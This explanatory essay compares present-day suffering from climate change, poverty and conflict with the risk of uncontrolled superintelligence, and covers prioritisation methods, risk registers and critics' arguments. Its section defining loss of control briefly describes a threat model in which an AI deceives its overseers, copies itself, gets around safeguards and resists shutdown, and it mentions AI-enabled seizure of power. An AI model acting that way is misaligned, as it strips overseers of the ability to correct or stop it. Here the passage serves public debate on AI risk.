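# Present-day suffering from climate, poverty and conflict compared with the risk of uncontrolled superintelligence

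## What is being compared, and who compares it

Several billion people live in extreme poverty, close to armed conflict, or in places where climate change can easily harm them. Superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, does not exist, and if somebody builds it, it may stay under human control. People who compare the two usually want to decide which should get priority for limited money, working time and political attention. Suffering that is already happening seems to deserve these resources first. Others would put superintelligence first because they think that, if uncontrolled, it could kill everyone, including people now living with poverty and war, and that there may be little time left to prevent this.

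Some people make this comparison as part of their job. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts AI at the top of the organisation's list of world problems. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, grants that advanced AI could pose extreme risks but puts more urgent issues first. Doctors and public-health experts also make the comparison. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 17 threats, some with "extinction potential" and some without, according to IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026).

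Three round numbers describe the scale of present-day suffering: 3.6 billion people vulnerable to climate change, 1 billion in extreme poverty and 2 billion affected by conflict. The climate number is the top of a range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Its *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* (2022) estimates that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people live in highly vulnerable settings. The conflict number comes from a March 2022 speech by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, printed in the UN's *‘War’s Greatest Cost Is Its Human Toll’*, in which he said that a quarter of humanity, two billion people, lived in conflict-affected areas. The UN's *The Peace Outlook 2026* puts the share at over a quarter.

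The billion in extreme poverty is a round number that falls between current counts. For 2026, the UN's *No poverty* gives a figure of 826 million people living on less than $3 a day, and the World Bank gives 811 million. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), which measures deprivations in health, schooling and living conditions instead of income, counts 1.2 billion. Many people belong to more than one of the climate, poverty and conflict groups, so adding the headline figures to get 6.6 billion sufferers would count them more than once.

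### The terms on the AI side

A superintelligence would be far better than people at almost everything, including science, planning, persuasion and programming. Computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, and today's AI models outdo most experts at some tasks but fail at others that look easier. A superintelligence would not need to be conscious, hate anyone or have a body to meet the definition. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues adopted a similar definition for the sake of argument, but they doubted that performance on a set of tasks can capture intelligence, which comes in many forms.

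Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the usual account of how this might happen, in which a system acting on its own deceives its overseers, copies itself, gets around safeguards and resists shutdown. In the worst version, AI first improves AI faster than its makers can follow. Misuse is a different danger, because a terrorist who designs a virus with an AI model's help still controls the model. Newspaper talk of AI "doom" often covers both dangers.

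An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed half a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. A catastrophe can also be existential without killing everyone. Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, joined the company's board in September 2026. Axios reported that he wrote that he expects humans to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Even if some people survived, the catastrophe would be existential if they could never again decide their own future. The same would be true if a small group used obedient AI to seize power permanently, a case that 80,000 Hours lists next to loss of control.

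Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a traveller needs a train ticket for a meeting that may be cancelled. A non-refundable ticket costs $150 and a fully refundable one costs $170. If the chance of cancellation is one in ten, the refundable ticket has an expected cost of $153 (nine-tenths of $170), so the non-refundable ticket is slightly better. If the chance is one in five, the refundable ticket's expected cost falls to $136, which makes it clearly better even though the prices have not changed.

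The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes, where the probability matters even more. About 8 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-hundred chance that AI kills all of them comes to 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,000. Two people who agree that extinction would be the worst possible outcome, and who agree on the value of every human life, can therefore still reach opposite priorities because they disagree about how likely extinction is.

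The figure of 80 million expected deaths also describes no outcome that could occur, because in 99 cases out of 100 nobody dies and in the remaining case everybody does. Some people think this should make no difference to a decision, while others think a sure loss and a small chance of a huge one are too different to measure with a single number. Richards and colleagues object above all to calculations that treat extinction as infinitely bad, since any probability of it above zero then outweighs every other problem.

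### From the 2023 statement to the warnings of 2026

The argument reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement with a long list of signatures. The statement began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but leaders from Meta did not sign.

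The sentence is more modest than many of its critics and admirers thought. It gives no probability or date, and the word "alongside" places the risk of extinction from AI level with pandemics and nuclear war, not above them. It does not mention poverty or climate change. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, spoke of immediate AI risks such as malicious use and misinformation, and asked governments to confront the extinction risk as well.

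Objections came the same day. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They pointed to the ongoing pandemic, the nuclear danger from Russia's war in Ukraine, and climate change, which the signatories had left out. They argued that if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe out humanity, the companies should shut their data centres at once, and that if the danger was further off, as they believed most signatories thought, nearer problems should come first. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called such warnings "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

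In July 2023 Richards and three colleagues broadened the complaint, arguing that attention is finite and that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably draw it away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. One of the four writers is a vice president at Google, so the dispute was not simply between the industry and its critics.

Much of what these critics wanted to protect, however, was work on the harms that AI already causes: surveillance, biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. They cited climate change and war as further examples. Comparing the risk of superintelligence with the suffering of the billions of people in the headline figures is therefore broader than the comparison most critics had in mind in 2023, and an argument that succeeds in the narrower dispute may not apply to the broader one. A regulator who must choose between a rule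 on facial recognition and a rule on superintelligence faces a direct trade-off, but it is less obvious that a rule on superintelligence would take resources from a clinic in Niger.

People worried about superintelligence had a short answer to the charge that their concern was a distraction. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* says, "The world is, unfortunately, big enough for multiple issues". There can be several threats at once, but knowing this doesn't settle how to divide a budget among them.

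The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported that two of Anthropic's safety leads, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported him and warned of possible human extinction within years. Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views of Coxon's post. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a familiar message had reached a new audience.

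Critics again spoke of hype, this time charging that the companies wanted higher valuations and rules that would favour the firms already in the lead. But the argument had also changed since 2023, when Lazar and his co-authors assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off. By 2026 senior staff at a leading company were naming dates for it within the decade, so that assumption no longer fits the people who give the loudest warnings, whether or not their dates are right. Lazar and his co-authors had also challenged companies that believe such things to stop, and stopping is now a serious proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wanted the companies to give up their most autonomous and dangerously equipped systems and suggested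 that Congress might step in, although he does not believe that such systems can become superintelligent on their own.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether poverty or superintelligence "matters more" may be asking which problem is larger, which deserves the next dollar or hour, or which has the stronger moral claim. Writers on both sides switch between these questions, often within a paragraph, and much of the heated disagreement comes from people mistaking an answer to one question for an answer to another.

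Comparing the size of the two problems requires a common unit. The headline figures for climate, poverty and conflict count both people who are starving and people exposed to a flood that may not come, while estimates of AI risk give the probability of an event. To compare them, someone has to decide how bad a year of extreme poverty is relative to a death, and whether to count only people alive now or also those who would be born later if humanity survived.

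How large a problem is and how much good the next dollar or hour would do there are separate questions. Extra money may achieve little on an enormous problem, or others may already be paying for whatever can be done. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* illustrates this with poverty. About 40 million people in the United States live in relative poverty and about 800 million people worldwide live in extreme poverty, yet far more money goes to helping the smaller and richer group. Donors need to know how much is already being spent as well as how great the need is. The kind of resource matters too. A donor can move $100 from one cause to another in a minute, but an hour of a machine-learning researcher's time is worth a great deal in one field and very little in a vaccination campaign.

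Moral claims can give people a reason to prioritize one problem even when another is larger or help would achieve more there. The IPCC names colonialism and other historical inequity among the causes of vulnerability to climate change. Someone who takes that seriously may think that rich countries owe help as a debt, and a debt is still owed even if the money would achieve more elsewhere. Many people also feel that someone who is hungry today has a claim on them that a possible future victim lacks.

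People who prioritize AI risk can also argue on moral grounds that a few companies would be imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Axios compares these people to passengers who hear their aircraft's maker announce before take-off that its next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The passengers could object to that risk without comparing it to the number of deaths from malaria.

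The same person can answer the three questions differently without contradiction. Richards and colleagues favour some research on extinction from AI but deny that it should be a global priority. A donor might think that AI carries the greater expected harm, but send her next $100 to a malaria charity because she cannot tell what it would achieve in AI safety. She might also feel that people who are already ill have the stronger claim on her. Her brother, an engineer who trains AI models, might agree with all of this and still work on AI safety, because his skills would be of little use against malaria.

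## How global problems are ranked against each other

Donors and careers advisers often compare problems on three factors to decide where the next dollar or hour would do the most good. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed this method around 2013, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into an equation in late 2014. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good.

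### The three-factor formula

The equation multiplies three fractions, which from left to right stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel out, leaving good done per extra dollar. Splitting the estimate this way is useful because hardly anyone can guess directly what a dollar achieves against, say, nuclear war, but people can look up roughly how much others already spend and then debate the other factors.

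Hypothetical problem A causes 100 units of harm and receives $1 trillion, and doubling that funding would solve 10% of it. Hypothetical problem B causes 10 units of harm and receives $100 million, and doubling that funding would solve 1% of it.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 1 unit | 0.1 units |
| Share solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.1% | 0.01% |
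| Increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Good done by an extra $1 million | 0.00001 units | 0.001 units |

Suppose problem A causes 100 units of harm and receives $1 trillion, while problem B causes 10 units and receives $100 million. Suppose also that doubling B's budget would solve only a tenth as large a share of B as doubling A's budget would solve of A. An extra million dollars would still do 100 times as much good if spent on B, because B receives one ten-thousandth as much money. This comparison applies only to extra money. Moving A's whole trillion to B would remove at most 10 units of harm and leave nobody working on A.

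The advantage also shrinks as funding grows, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* describes logarithmic returns as the most plausible pattern, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. The first 1% of B would then cost $100 million, the next 1% $200 million and the next $400 million. Once B's funding reaches $10 billion, an extra dollar does no more good there than it does on A. A donor who spent $9.9 billion to bring B to that point would do nearly five times as much good as by giving the same sum to A. That is still a good reason to choose B, but the advantage is far smaller than 100 times.

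Wrong guesses can distort the ranking as much as diminishing returns can. If doubling B's budget solved 0.01% of the problem instead of 1%, the two problems would tie. An error that large is hard to notice when the problem is a catastrophe that has never happened. Smaller errors can also compound. If the estimate for each of the three factors is five times too favourable to B, the combined error is a factor of 125, and A should have come first.

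Tractability may vary less than people think. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post from the same forum, argues that one problem can easily be 300 times larger than another, but that saying one is 100 times more tractable is a very strong claim. For that to be true, one problem would have to be unusually easy, returns would have to depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern, or the harder problem would have to lack any feasible plan. Some people believe there is no feasible plan for controlling superintelligence, and if they are right, the post's argument does not rule out a difference that large.

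### How 80,000 Hours moved from global health to AI

80,000 Hours uses a points version of the formula, described in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Two extra points on any factor represent a tenfold increase in that factor, so users add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. B's hundredfold lead over A would come to four points. The organisation is reasonably confident in a lead of four points or more and treats a lead of three or fewer as a close call.

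The founders of 80,000 Hours considered several other problems before AI. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, co-founder Benjamin Todd describes how they started in 2009 with global health, after learning that money goes much further among the world's poorest people than in rich countries. They then looked at factory farming, which affects far more animals than there are people and receives a tiny fraction of the funding. Next they considered future generations, who cannot vote or buy anything and could greatly outnumber everyone alive today.

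Counting future people led them to focus on risks that could prevent those people from existing. They concluded that climate change would do enormous damage but probably would not end civilisation, and that it already received far more money than work on engineered pandemics, which they first wrote about in 2014. They moved AI to the top of their list in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected.

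Until then, the founders had mostly changed their minds by extending their moral concern to people in distant countries, then to animals, then to people not yet born. Their move to AI also depended on a forecast about the technology.

Estimates of AI risk's lead over other problems have varied. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that in 2016 AI risk scored highest of ten areas, and that the scores made it more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, which scored lowest. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours now suggests that it is about 100 times as promising as the best global health work. This figure starts from the estimate that AI risk receives less than 1% as much investment, which would make extra work about 100 times as effective if scale were equal and returns were logarithmic.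 The larger scale of an existential catastrophe should raise the figure, though the lower tractability of AI work should offset some of that. Todd keeps 100 as an attempt to balance these and other considerations.

The scale factor involves an even larger judgement about how much future generations count. To compare unlike problems, 80,000 Hours uses a table of rough equivalents, in which ending extreme poverty has the same score as a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction, or as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. These are far from equal if only people alive now count. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million expected lives once, or 3.2 billion years of life if each person has perhaps 40 years left. Ending extreme poverty, at a billion healthy years a year, would save more than that in a little over three years. The two can be equal only if future generations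 count for a good deal. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says its choice of yardsticks is not fully up to date.

*Our list of the most pressing world problems* says that global health might come first for people who reject the organisation's views on AI, existential risk, future generations, uncertain projects and the moral importance of animals. Someone who rejected only its concern for animals and future people, but still expected transformative AI by 2030, would probably not put global health first, because AI and engineered pandemics also threaten people alive today. Beliefs about AI may therefore matter more to the ranking than longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

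In April 2025 80,000 Hours directed its own work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as humans can. It called the decision a bet in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). The page referred to AGI by 2030 until January 2026, when the organisation changed this to "within the next decade" because it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than earlier. Two months after the shift, *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added the risk that small groups could use AI to seize power, and ranked it near the top. Loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics are now nearly tied for first place, and global health and climate change are at the end of the main list.

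80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI and warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current. This makes its ranking less useful for comparing AI with poverty, because its global health estimates will become outdated while it continues to update those for AI.

### False precision, systemic change and double counting

Multiplying three guesses gives an answer that looks much more exact than it is. 80,000 Hours largely agrees, and tells readers to take the summed scores with "a lot of salt". Work on one problem sometimes scores as 10,000 times more effective than work on another. The organisation does not believe these differences, because a very high score may be a mistake and work on an unpromising problem may prove useful in unexpected ways. It still defends scoring, arguing that real differences between problems are often so large that even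 poor measurements beat intuition, and that writing down assumptions makes it easier for others to find the errors.

In one set of data on health treatments in poor countries, the best treatment was 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Researchers later corrected mistakes that had exaggerated the top result, but the best treatments were still far ahead. They could make these corrections because trials had measured what the treatments achieved. Nobody can check cost-effectiveness estimates for preventing an AI catastrophe this way, so errors in them may go uncorrected for years.

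How broadly a problem is defined can also affect its ranking. 80,000 Hours points out that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Comparing loss of control over superintelligence with "poverty" or "climate change" sets a fairly narrow problem against very broad ones. A fairer comparison might use the best opportunities within each, such as malaria prevention and a particular kind of safety research.

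Other critics think the method leads people away from politics. They argue that poverty persists partly because of trade rules, debt and bad government, and that donors seeking a measurable return on each extra dollar will buy bed nets rather than address these causes. Rachel Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, repeats the criticism that effective altruists rely too heavily on numbers and care too little about rights, equality and justice.

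80,000 Hours replies that it does not demand rigorous evidence for everything, because this would rule out research and advocacy, which have been among the most powerful ways to make a difference. It supports projects with a small but realistic chance of huge success, and praises the campaigners who persuaded hundreds of companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Its high ranking of AI risk supports this reply, because the effects of AI safety work are at least as hard to measure as those of a campaign for debt relief.

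Part of the objection still holds. The usual formula fits problems where each extra dollar does less than the one before, but a political movement may achieve almost nothing until it is large enough to win. The philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version that also covers constant and increasing returns by replacing neglectedness with "leverage", the effect of existing work on the value of additional work. The complaint about justice remains even with this change, because the formula adds up good done and includes a debt owed for climate damage only if somebody decides to count repayment as a good.

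People can also count the same advantage twice. Someone who scores tractability by how easily a newcomer could make progress will give a high score to a problem nobody has tried to solve, then reward it again for being neglected. 80,000 Hours tried to prevent this in 2017 by redefining tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources spent on it would solve, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* describes. The neglectedness score separately accounts for the fact that doubling $1 million takes far less money than doubling $1 billion.

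The definition is hard to use because few people have a sense of what doubling the current effort would achieve. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to neglectedness and defines the other factor badly. A commenter on *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* found it odd to break one's best estimate of a cause's effectiveness into three pieces and recombine them, losing information at each step. The commenter thought the method more helpful to people who know how important a problem is overall but not what extra work on it would achieve. Many newcomers to both poverty and AI are in that position.

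Rankings can also miscount work that helps with a problem unintentionally. Little money goes directly to preventing ageing, for example, but a great deal of biomedical research contributes to it. AI companies likewise spend money on making their models follow instructions because customers want this, and some of that work may reduce the risk of losing control of AI. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score to compensate. Leaving out the indirect effort without lowering the tractability score will make AI safety look like a higher priority than it is.

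### Healthy years and dollars

Economists often compare particular projects in a common unit instead of using the three factors. In health, this unit may be the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of full health counts as two. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is similar but counts the healthy years that a treatment provides.

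A health service that measures benefits in healthy years can set a threshold, the most it will normally pay for one healthy year. Britain's National Health Service and many US government agencies will pay more than $30,000, according to 80,000 Hours. A threshold lets officials compare a cancer drug with a hip operation without deciding which condition matters more.

Thresholds are less helpful outside medicine. A refugee who has lost her home and her country but is physically well may add almost nothing to the DALY count. The method also depends on knowing what a project achieves, which 80,000 Hours says is extremely hard for political advocacy, original research and any field without well-studied interventions. AI safety falls into all three categories and malaria treatment into none, which helps explain why people who insist on cost-effectiveness data tend to end up in global health.

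A benefit-cost ratio can be used to compare responses to different kinds of problems because it converts every benefit into money. A project that costs $1 million and produces benefits worth $15 million has a ratio of 15. The Copenhagen Consensus, a project started by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, asks economists to use these ratios to help rank responses to world problems. Its first panel, in 2004, put controlling HIV and AIDS at the top and proposals to limit climate change at the bottom.

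To calculate a benefit-cost ratio, economists have to put a monetary value on a life, and if they base it on what people can afford to pay for safety, poor people's lives get a lower value. They also have to choose a discount rate, the percentage of value a benefit loses for each year it is delayed. At 5% a year, a benefit of $1 million that arrives in a century is worth about $7,600 today, and at 1% it is worth about $370,000. Much of the benefit of limiting climate change arrives late, and so does nearly all the value of preventing extinction if future generations are counted. A difference of a few percentage points in the discount rate can therefore move either problem from the top of a list to the bottom.

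### Official registers and expert surveys

Governments, by contrast, rank dangers to prepare for emergencies. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and place it on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, which covered an earlier edition. An official document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that without such scenarios, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

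*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) begins its list of the most significant risks with a pandemic. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* (2026) reported that the register also highlights AI-assisted cyber attacks on infrastructure, which are a misuse of AI rather than a loss of control over it.

Such a grid is a poor guide to either side of the comparison between present suffering and superintelligence. The register covers sudden events that need an emergency response and are likely to occur within two to five years, according to *Climate Change* (2025), a written answer to Parliament by the minister Dan Jarvis. Chronic hunger is not a sudden event, and most of the world's extreme poverty is outside Britain anyway. The separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers slower dangers, 26 in all.

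Rankings may leave out the most extreme dangers altogether. The *Health security risk assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), which uses a similar method, discards extreme or implausible variations before officials give scores. Even if human extinction passed that stage, it could score the same as a very bad pandemic, because a five-point scale gives its highest mark to every disaster above a certain size. Past frequencies can also mislead officials about likelihood. According to Professional Security, a flood that used to come once in 100 years now comes once in three years in some places.

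For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to rate the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over the next two years and over the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Armed conflict between states fell from fifth to 12th, and extreme weather rose from fourth to first.

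Either side could quote these results, but the rankings depend on what the experts were asked. When they had to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% named AI. That put it eighth, compared with 30th for severity over two years. The AI category also includes lost jobs and other social effects, so its fifth place over ten years is little evidence of how many experts fear losing control of superintelligence. Extreme poverty is not among the 33 risks, and the closest entries are inequality and lack of economic opportunity.

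Such a survey measures concern, and concern can change faster than the danger. Every environmental risk received a lower two-year severity score than the year before, although nothing suggests that the climate had become safer. The experts also gave no opinion on what extra money would achieve, so a donor cannot work out from their answers where to send it.

### Dividing a budget between moral outlooks

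Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, selects causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, but it does not put all its money into the highest-scoring cause. In *Worldview Diversification*, it describes dividing resources among four worldviews. One favours measurable improvements in people's lives, especially those of the very poor, and another favours preventing global catastrophes. The other two emphasise scientific progress and animal welfare.

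Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) compares a malaria charity that saved a year of human life for about $100 with campaigns that gave a hen the equivalent of an extra year of life for about one cent. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar, but if hens do not matter, the campaigns do no good. How much hens matter is a question of values, so more data on hens or malaria will not settle it.

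Karnofsky also argued that diminishing returns are a reason to spread money across worldviews. Suppose a funder can choose among ten worldviews, one of which offers five times as much good as each of the others, and that giving any of them ten times as much money achieves only twice as much. Putting the whole budget into the best one yields 10 units of good. Splitting it equally yields 5 units from the best and 9 from the rest combined, or 14 in total. Spreading the money is no longer better if one worldview is hundreds of times better than the others, as some people who prioritise AI risk believe theirs is.

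Karnofsky also made an argument about fairness, imagining people with different values who reach an agreement before any of them knows who will be rich. They might well agree that whoever got the money should fund the best opportunities under everyone's values. Karnofsky estimated that the rich person would then achieve about half as much by their own values, while the others would gain a great deal.

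These arguments suit an organisation with hundreds of millions of dollars better than a person with $100, who will not exhaust the best opportunities in any area. Coefficient Giving says that smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area. The arguments also don't determine how large each area's share should be. Coefficient Giving admits that it has no precise formula for this, so two funders could both follow the approach while one gave a tenth of its budget to AI safety and the other gave more than half.

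## The case for putting present suffering first

A funder who spends nearly everything on relieving suffering from climate change, poverty and war, and little or nothing on the risk from superintelligence, can defend that choice with four arguments. The suffering is already visible, whereas an AI catastrophe is only forecast. People know how to relieve much of it and lack only the money or the political will. Those who suffer are owed help as a matter of justice, especially where somebody else caused the harm. Talk of superintelligence gives authority to the companies trying to build it. These arguments are independent of one another, and few writers make all four.

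### Two groups of critics

Many critics who complain that superintelligence overshadows real problems mean the harm that AI does today. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices calculate their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. It also describes content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who spend their days looking at child abuse and other violence to train AI filters, for a fraction of Silicon Valley pay. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, raises concerns about election misinformation, discrimination by algorithms and the spread of data centres. Lazar and colleagues are also mostly concerned with AI's present harms.

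Other critics are concerned with climate change, poverty and war. In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) compares fear of AI to a scarecrow that distracts people while "an inferno devours the field". The philosopher Amia Srinivasan thought that effective altruists' reasoning leads to the question "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) quote this question in *AI and the falling sky*. They fall between the two groups of critics because they worry about unfair algorithms as well as drug-resistant infections and nuclear weapons.

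The two groups want different things, though people often quote them as if they agreed. A law against monitoring warehouse workers would address one of O'Sullivan's complaints without helping a family whose harvest has failed. The moderators would gain nothing from a grant for malaria nets, which would help some very poor families.

The groups do overlap on energy. O'Sullivan cites the 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants that Elon Musk's AI company releases in Boxtown, a largely Black, working-class part of Memphis, and Prideaux counts the electricity that data centres use as part of the climate problem. Both writers would welcome slower AI development, as would many people who fear extinction.

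### Harm that people can already count

Prideaux's essay begins at a monthly gathering of her neighbours, a few weeks after floods in Nepal and Tibet. Some of them could not reach people they knew in the region. Others were looking at a meme that gave AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. She objects that climate change has already done huge damage. Economists measure the losses in hundreds of billions of dollars, and she cites an estimate of 96,893 deaths in a single year from one kind of climate harm.

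She also accuses the public of a double standard. She traces the 10 percent claim to a 2025 survey of 272 AI experts, who judged that many categories of AI risk had at least that chance of a "catastrophic outcome". The survey defined this as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses before 2030, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. It had no question about extinction. She writes that people found this threshold apocalyptic when it concerned AI. For decades, by her account, climate scientists had to meet ever higher standards of proof and still saw equal or greater harm treated as a matter for debate.

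Her correction matters because, by her own figures, climate change has already passed the survey's financial threshold without causing human extinction. But the 10 percent claim does not depend on a misread survey. Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. That is one researcher's judgement, not a finding about the whole field, but it is about extinction. Prideaux accepts some risk and says that it "rolls my gut".

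It is also doubtful that AI warnings get an easier hearing. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, demands "extraordinary evidence" for the claim in the book's title, much as sceptics once did of climate scientists. Mudd argues in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* that people can picture the mushroom clouds of nuclear war and the morgues of a pandemic, but that loss of control over superintelligence is described in terms of probabilities and alignment failures, which few can picture. Prideaux, by contrast, thinks people find the AI catastrophe too easy to imagine. They may both be right, since a film about killer robots is vivid but not much like what researchers fear.

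Even if the double standard exists, it could be a reason to demand more proof about AI or to regret having demanded so much about the climate. When the environmentalist Bill McKibben wrote *The End of Nature* almost forty years ago, most of the damage from global warming was still a forecast. A reader who put observed harm first would have ranked global warming well below the famines and wars of the time, and would have been wrong to ignore it. In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) calls the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat the world has faced, but he also takes the extinction warnings seriously enough to want to "pull the plug" on AI while that is still possible.

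The comparison with climate science is limited because early climate forecasts rested on well-understood physics, while estimates of AI risk rest largely on expert opinion. Loi and colleagues say such estimates have false precision. The odds of a coin can be learned by tossing it many times, but an unprecedented event has no past cases to count, so a survey of AI scientists collects only personal judgements.

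Price (2024), a Cambridge philosopher, replies in *Big bang, low bar* that people who manage risk seldom have anything better. Price gives the example of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. There had not been thousands of shuttle launches from which to measure the failure rate. NASA's managers aimed for a rate of one in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards put it nearer one in 100. The night before the launch, engineers who had designed the shuttle's seals warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them. Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

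Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and Price treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk that anyone should accept from AI that could kill everyone. But a risk can be worth taking seriously without deserving priority. A one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 800 expected deaths, far fewer than the 96,893 climate deaths that Prideaux cites for one year. Price's principle is enough to show that critics should not dismiss the danger, but anyone who wants to put it before malaria or floods has to argue that the probability is much higher, as Hubinger does.

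The word "observed" can also mislead. Money spent today can only prevent harm that has not happened yet, so the case for climate spending also rests on a forecast, although a much better one because scientists have measured the trend. Donors can be confident about present suffering, which is a good reason to put it first when two harms look about equally large, but they cannot infer from this how large the other harm is. For example, a town's residents can use fifty years of flood records to estimate how many lives better flood defences could save, but not to judge whether a new dam upstream is sound.

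### Remedies that people already know

Much present suffering continues even though people know what to do about it. O'Sullivan proposes regulating the software that manages workers, supporting content moderators, limiting surveillance and auditing biased systems, and considers these ordinary political tasks. Lazar and colleagues add that this work can start without an unpredictable scientific advance. Remedies for poverty are often simpler still. Malaria nets, vaccines and cash have worked in many countries, and more funding would provide more of all three.

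In *AGI*, Rowson (2026) doubts that the world's major problems, except perhaps in medicine, come from a lack of intelligence, because greed, warmongering, bad incentives and the pursuit of status seem to explain them better. If so, the usual promise that advanced AI will end poverty and fix the climate is weak, and the world is taking a large risk for a doubtful benefit. One can accept this argument against building superintelligence and still support protecting people from it. Rowson thinks the danger is real if AI systems have begun to improve themselves and nobody can rely on alignment.

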